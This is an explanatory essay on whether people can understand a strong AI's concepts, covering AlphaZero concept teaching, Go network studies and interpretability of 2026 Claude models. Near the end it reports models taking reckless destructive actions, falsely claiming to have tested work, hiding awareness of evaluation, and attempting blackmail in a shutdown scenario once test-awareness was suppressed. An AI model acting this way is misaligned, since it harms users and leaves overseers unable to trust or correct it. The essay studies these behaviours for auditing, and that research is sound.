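Suppose, in an invented example with two units, that the chosen line's activation is 2 higher in the first unit and 1 lower in the second at every step. The inequality needs a margin, because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. With a margin of 1, 2v₁ − v₂ must be at least 1. Using only the first unit requires v₁ = 0.5, while using only the second requires v₂ = −1. The first option has the smaller total absolute value, so the method returns (0.5, 0), a concept that uses only the first unit. The layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 units, and each concept has to satisfy many inequalities at once.

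They wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, since these were more likely to be new to people, so they chose positions from its games in which two strong versions disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

### How many candidates survived

Many of the directions the method finds are useless because they stand for known concepts or apply to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages.

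The researchers first tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped. In the examples they plot, the students trained on the concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the students trained on the concept reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

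The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every number of directions they tried.

The teachability stage, which requires a student that doesn't already know the concept, removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty test removed 27.1% of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

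### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

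| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles. The gain is at most 2.7 times this larger standard error, so it is probably real but much less certain than the published figure implies.

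It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Unlike the AI students, they had no comparison group that trained on random positions. They may have become used to AlphaZero's style and started to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely for players who search for non-obvious ideas all the time.

One puzzle illustrates the new concepts. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to a square where Black could drive it away by pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed. White could therefore later give up the queen (nine points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six points together) and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

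Players know every element of this plan. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and queen sacrifices, though rare, are famous. The combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it useful but "not natural". The grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to solving 2 of 4. It seems to be one of the unfamiliar concepts that people can learn with effort.

Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They roughly describe the concept as using tactical threats to serve long-term aims, but warn that this may not capture it fully. Been Kim, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the proposal to coin new words for machine concepts. In the chess study, they taught with examples instead, so they didn't need words. A player can benefit from a concept learned this way, but an auditor would struggle to use one that nobody can state.

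### Why the results give no share

The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts that are new to them. It can't show what proportion they could learn, because the researchers kept only the small share of concepts that were easy to teach to another program. The success rate of 8 in 13 applies only to that share.

The rejected 97.6% doesn't give the proportion either. Some of those candidates were probably old ideas or quirks of one position, while others may be real concepts too hard to teach from a few examples. If 976 of 1,000 candidates were rejected at this stage, the number of real but unteachable concepts among them could be close to zero or in the hundreds. The student was also an earlier version of the teacher, with the same design. It might learn things that no person could, or fail to learn something that a good human teacher could explain quickly.

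The concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve are also a poor guide to what people cannot learn. The participants had limited time to study, and with four puzzles before and four after, a player could understand a concept and still score no higher. The search did not cover concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

Chess is also an unusually favourable setting for validating new concepts. Centuries of written theory and recorded games give a fair picture of what people know, and researchers can use an engine to check which move is better. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because validation is harder at the frontier of science or medicine.

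Other researchers cannot simply repeat the study because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The paper uses a new kind of sparse autoencoder designed to find features that differ between sets of activations, and it reports new strategic concepts. Only an experiment with people can show whether strong players could learn these concepts and win more games with them.

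### What players have learned from Go programs

Filan observed that Go players had learned from the programs' moves but, to his knowledge, not from their internals. He wasn't sure whether this was for lack of trying. Evidence that players learned from the moves has since become much stronger.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) finds that human Go players' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and that players also made more moves that were new to the game. To check whether players had simply memorised the programs' best moves, the researchers removed every human move that matched the program's choice. The remaining moves still improved sharply. This suggests that players had absorbed some of the reasons behind the moves, although the paper leaves open whether novelty caused the improvement and how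 the programs helped. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also studies play from the outside, using the Go program KataGo to calculate how much strategic tension a position contains.

If players can pick up a program's concepts by watching it, those concepts are within human reach. But players pick up only the concepts they are able to learn, so this evidence is selective in the same way as the chess experiment. It is also weak evidence about interpretability, because the players did not examine the program's weights or activations.

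### Inside Go networks

Researchers have also looked inside Go networks, mainly for concepts that people already have. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses 10,000 games with written comments on the moves. The researchers ran the positions through two networks, one trained to imitate moves and the other trained by reinforcement learning, and trained probes on their layers to predict which Go terms the commentators would use. The probes predicted the terms with useful accuracy on both networks, and did best on the later layers. So a network can play in an unfamiliar style and still represent many of the concepts people use to describe the game.

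The forum post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines how the network Leela Zero judges ladders. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture some stones while the other extends them in a zigzag across the board. A single stone on the far side can decide who wins, so beginners often misjudge ladders. The researchers identified a very small set of components causally responsible for the network's judgement. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it concerns what the network uses.

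They also found that Leela Zero uses the top edge of the board to store information about the probability of passing, and checkerboard patterns to store information about the value of the position. Both quantities have ordinary meanings despite being stored in unexpected places, so strange activations are poor evidence of strange concepts. Strange activations do make familiar concepts harder to recover, which was Filan's other objection.

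These studies recovered terms and techniques that Go players already knew. The closest thing to a reply to Filan is a chess study in which Schut and colleagues started from a network's activations and taught people something that was probably new to them.

A blind spot in Go programs complicates the view that superhuman concepts are crisp. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, the empty points next to it, and beginners learn to count these among their first lessons. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained adversarial programs to beat KataGo. According to a comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, one of them makes KataGo misjudge how many liberties a large circular group has, then captures the group before KataGo reacts. The attack also works to some extent against Leela Zero. The commenter proposed a mechanism and suggested looking for it inside the network.

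If that description is right, a program that beats the best human players has a confused concept of a liberty, which every human player understands. The program's concept works in ordinary positions but fails when the stones form a ring. It therefore belongs in the valley of Olah's graph, even though the program itself belongs at the far right. The earlier suggestion that each task has its own curve may then apply even within a single game. An auditor who expected only crisp concepts from a superhuman system would not think to check the simplest ones.

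## Where the frontier models of 2026 sit on the curve

AlphaZero only plays board games, so its strength is fairly easy to compare with that of people. A large language model does thousands of tasks, some better than specialists and others worse, which makes it harder to place on Olah's curve. The strongest models of 2026 could still be in the valley, with mostly confused concepts, climbing towards the peak as their concepts become crisper, or already past the peak in the domains where they outperform people.

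In the December 2022 forum post that revived the discussion, the author guessed that GPT-2 was near the bottom of the valley and much bigger models were a little further along, but found GPT-3 confusing because it was already superhuman in some respects. These guesses are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody in the discussion had measurements, and the author treated each model as a single point on the graph.

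### Strength by domain

The clearest superhuman results are in mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that, according to OpenAI, its model GPT-6 Astra had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in fields such as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and lattice cryptography. It also reported that an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem from 1859. Specialists had been stuck on these problems, so the results show that models sometimes outperform them. They don't show how often, because the companies chose which results to publicise. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems Astra had tried and failed to solve.

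In cybersecurity, the strongest Claude model of June 2026 was Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the two as versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Strength is uneven even within this field. Claude Opus 5, released in July, improved at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, according to its own *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Its largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in programming with little supervision, operating a computer and long office projects. These comparisons are all between models, so they don't show how the models compare with skilled people.

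Anthropic compared its models with people in AI research. It judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers and Opus 5 to be not close to replacing its research staff. The company lists among Mythos 5's shortcomings one case in which the model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, and another in which it falsely claimed to have tested its work from end to end. Opus 5 gave confident answers in a surprising number of cases where it was unsure.

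| Task | Strength compared with people | Place on the curve, if each task has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Some open problems in mathematics | Ahead on the problems solved | Past the peak |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Unclear, but improving | Unclear |
| Long software tasks | Unclear, but improving | Unclear |
| AI research and engineering | Behind Anthropic's staff | Before the peak |

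The last column assumes that the curve is right. A model can solve an open problem by working on it for a long time with familiar concepts, so superhuman results don't prove that its concepts are alien. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to check the placements.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for patterns of activity that make a Claude model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and repeats the main tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

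Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activations h of one layer at one position in a text. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation would alter the final layer's activations, at the same position and at all later ones. These effects form a matrix, known in calculus as a Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 texts gives a single matrix J for the layer. Multiplying J by h estimates what the activations would typically contribute to the final layer, and the model's own output step turns this estimate into a score for every token:

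scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The researchers then read off the highest-scoring tokens.

The averaging shrinks effects that occur in only a few texts. Suppose a change in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in all 1,000 texts, and the score of "eight" by 10 in just ten of them. The average effect is 2 for "spider" but only 0.1 for "eight", so the lens links that direction with "spider".

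When Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a similar test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

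They call the combinations of these word directions the J-space. To test whether it has a special role, they split the pattern of activity for a concept into a J-space part, which had only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same size, asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and then used one part or the other to swap in a different item. The J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

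Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation of the swaps. The directions for France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness", so replacing one partly replaces the other. He thinks this is unlikely in Sonnet 4.5, because in the relevant layers swapping the intermediate step worked significantly better than swapping the answer. He also replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but on some of the prompts he checked, the two swaps worked about equally well.

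These findings fit the rising part of the curve, because the model uses a single recognisable concept to answer several kinds of question. They also complicate placing a model by domain, since it can use the same concept of France in a geography answer, a translation or a financial analysis. A model is probably better described as a spread of points, with some concepts and mechanisms in the valley, others near the peak and perhaps some beyond it.

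The study provides only a hint about how readability changes with strength. When the researchers told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. This could be because larger models follow instructions like these better. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the J-space as a whole changes with model size.

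### What the lens leaves out

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, and about 25 word directions were active at a typical position. But its share of the variance doesn't measure its share of the computation. Variance is a squared quantity, so a component with 10% of the variance has about 32% of the whole pattern's length (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The swaps show that a small component can have a large effect.

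Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position shows more directly what the rest of the network can do. Without them, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it became worse at translation and summarising than the smaller Haiku 4.5 left intact.

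Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives an example of knowledge that the model uses without the J-space. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 was working with a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

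Much of the activity outside the J-space seems to be routine. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features and found that the features outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. In another of the commentaries, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give the example of a model tracking the number of characters in a line of text to predict line breaks. This count enters the J-space only when a task explicitly requires it. But routine mechanisms aren't necessarily easy to understand, and in a strong model they could include methods that people don't have.

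Nanda distinguishes the variables that a model stores from the algorithms that compute them. The lens finds only variables. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed the protein's biological function. People can't normally infer this from a string of letters, so the ability may be superhuman, but the model may also have memorised the sequence, which Nanda identifies as that of a well-known fluorescent protein. Either way, the function is a familiar concept. Any alien concepts the model used to infer it would be in the steps that the lens doesn't show.

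### Internal analyses in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and in 2026 it used interpretability in these reports mainly to look for misbehaviour. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that analysis, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

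Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's request. Anthropic says its internal analyses indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. The model also showed significant rates of awareness that it was being tested or graded, and did not always say so.

The features in these accounts all match concepts people already have, such as manipulation, guilt, being tested and, for security engineers, backdoors. If the labels are accurate, this is evidence that even the strongest models still represent many concepts that people can recognise. It also suggests that looking inside a model can already help with auditing, which was Olah's original purpose.

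### Familiar, unfamiliar and unexplained features

The published examples may make models look more familiar inside than they are. The Jacobian lens can only describe activity in words from the model's vocabulary. A concept that people don't have would have no word, so it would appear as several loosely related words or not at all. Audits have a similar bias because they start from a list of worries. Researchers who search for signs of deception will find features related to deception, and have little reason to write about the ones nobody understands.

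Labels can also make a feature seem closer to a human concept than it is. "Guilt and shame" may be only the nearest human category for a feature that is also active in passages that seem unrelated to guilt.

Some of the activity researchers have examined remains unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words at some positions and layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise in the method, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they failed to recognise. They also didn't characterise these cases systematically, so the study doesn't show how common they are or whether they become more common in stronger models.

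Selective reporting could hide a large drop in the share of features that auditors can explain. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 features of one model, can explain 700 of them, and publish the 20 most relevant to safety. If they could explain only 300 in the next model, they could still publish 20 clear examples, and the two reports would look equally reassuring. A better test would sample features at random and report the share that experts cannot explain, with separate figures for tasks where the model does worse than people, about as well, and better. Researchers found unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero only after designing a search for them.

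The 2026 evidence therefore supports placing different parts of a model at different points on the curve. The concepts that Claude models can put into words seem crisp and human enough to belong near the peak or on the way up to it. The evidence for where to place the rest of the model is much weaker, and those parts could be confused, alien or not yet explained.

### Mathematical proofs as indirect evidence

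If a model has mathematical concepts that people lack, specialists might struggle to follow its proofs. OpenAI's proofs from 2026 provide some indirect evidence on this. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that for any fixed δ above zero, the number would eventually stay below n^(1+δ). The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, independent mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper, and Will Sawin later showed that δ = 0.014 works. OpenAI's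 *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the disproof has already inspired further work. Mathematicians clearly understood the proof, since they could explain it and use it to find a specific value of δ.

The ten results that OpenAI announced next, by 1 August, are harder to interpret. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that an internal version of Astra found the solutions and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model also rewrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. noze explains that a reader who trusts the software needs to check only that twelve formal statements match the claims, instead of reading 249 pages. The review status in the files was "agent-reviewed", and peer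 review had not yet begun.

Machine checking can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody understands why, so the Lean versions don't show whether specialists can follow the arguments. Specialists may be able to follow some of the ten but not others. The Lean versions do limit how alien the concepts in a proof can be, because every term must be defined using mathematics that people already know. A definition can still be too long or strange for anyone to find useful.

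A proof may not contain the concepts the model used to find it. A chess player can explain why a winning sequence works without being able to say what made the first move look promising, and something similar may be true of a model choosing which approaches to try. OpenAI also released a narration of how the model reached each solution, but Willison notes that a model reconstructed it from reasoning the company did not publish. People also helped prepare the manuscripts, and may have replaced unusual ways of thinking with standard ones. A readable proof is therefore good evidence that people can learn from a model's result, but weaker evidence that the model's internal concepts are familiar.

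### Four reasons a stronger model may be harder to understand

If people find the next generation of models harder to understand, there are at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies. Only one of these, alien concepts, would produce the fall in interpretability that Olah predicted.

| Cause | Sign that it is at work | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greater size | Each part is as easy to explain as before, but there are more parts | More labour or automation |
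| Lagging tools | The same model becomes easier to read with a better tool | Better tools |
| Alien concepts | A feature behaves consistently, but experts with good tools can't describe it in terms they know | Learning the concept |
| Misleading behaviour | What the model does or writes doesn't match its internal activity | Inspecting the activity directly |

Size is the simplest cause, because more features take longer to describe even if none of them is strange.

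Interpretability tools can miss recognisable concepts that a model already has. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step directly to a layer's activations, and its results become hard to interpret in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens finds recognisable concepts in some of those layers. It still has gaps that have nothing to do with alien concepts. It shows "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, as two separate words, and it may miss familiar ideas that take a whole phrase to express. Nanda expects it to overlook important things and to produce many false positives.

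Evidence for alien concepts would have to rule out these explanations. Researchers would need to find features that respond consistently and affect the output, but that experts still can't describe after the tools have improved. If Olah is right, such features should also be more common in tasks where a model outperforms people. Some of the readings that Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret might reflect alien concepts, but they didn't test for this pattern.

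A model's behaviour can mislead observers even when every concept involved is familiar. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Some of those words have other uses, so the edit may have removed more than awareness of the test. Even so, an observer who saw only the original runs would have thought the model safer than it was.

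Written reasoning, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer, is also becoming harder to use for oversight. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and fuller of jargon than that of earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's was harder to monitor. But this text is part of a model's output, not a record of its internal computation. It does help the model work out an answer, because the model can read back its earlier steps. With the J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on mathematical word problems when it wrote the steps out than when it didn't. Each token still comes from a pass through all the network's layers, which the text doesn't describe. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. How readable a model's reasoning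 is therefore needn't match how familiar its concepts are to humans.
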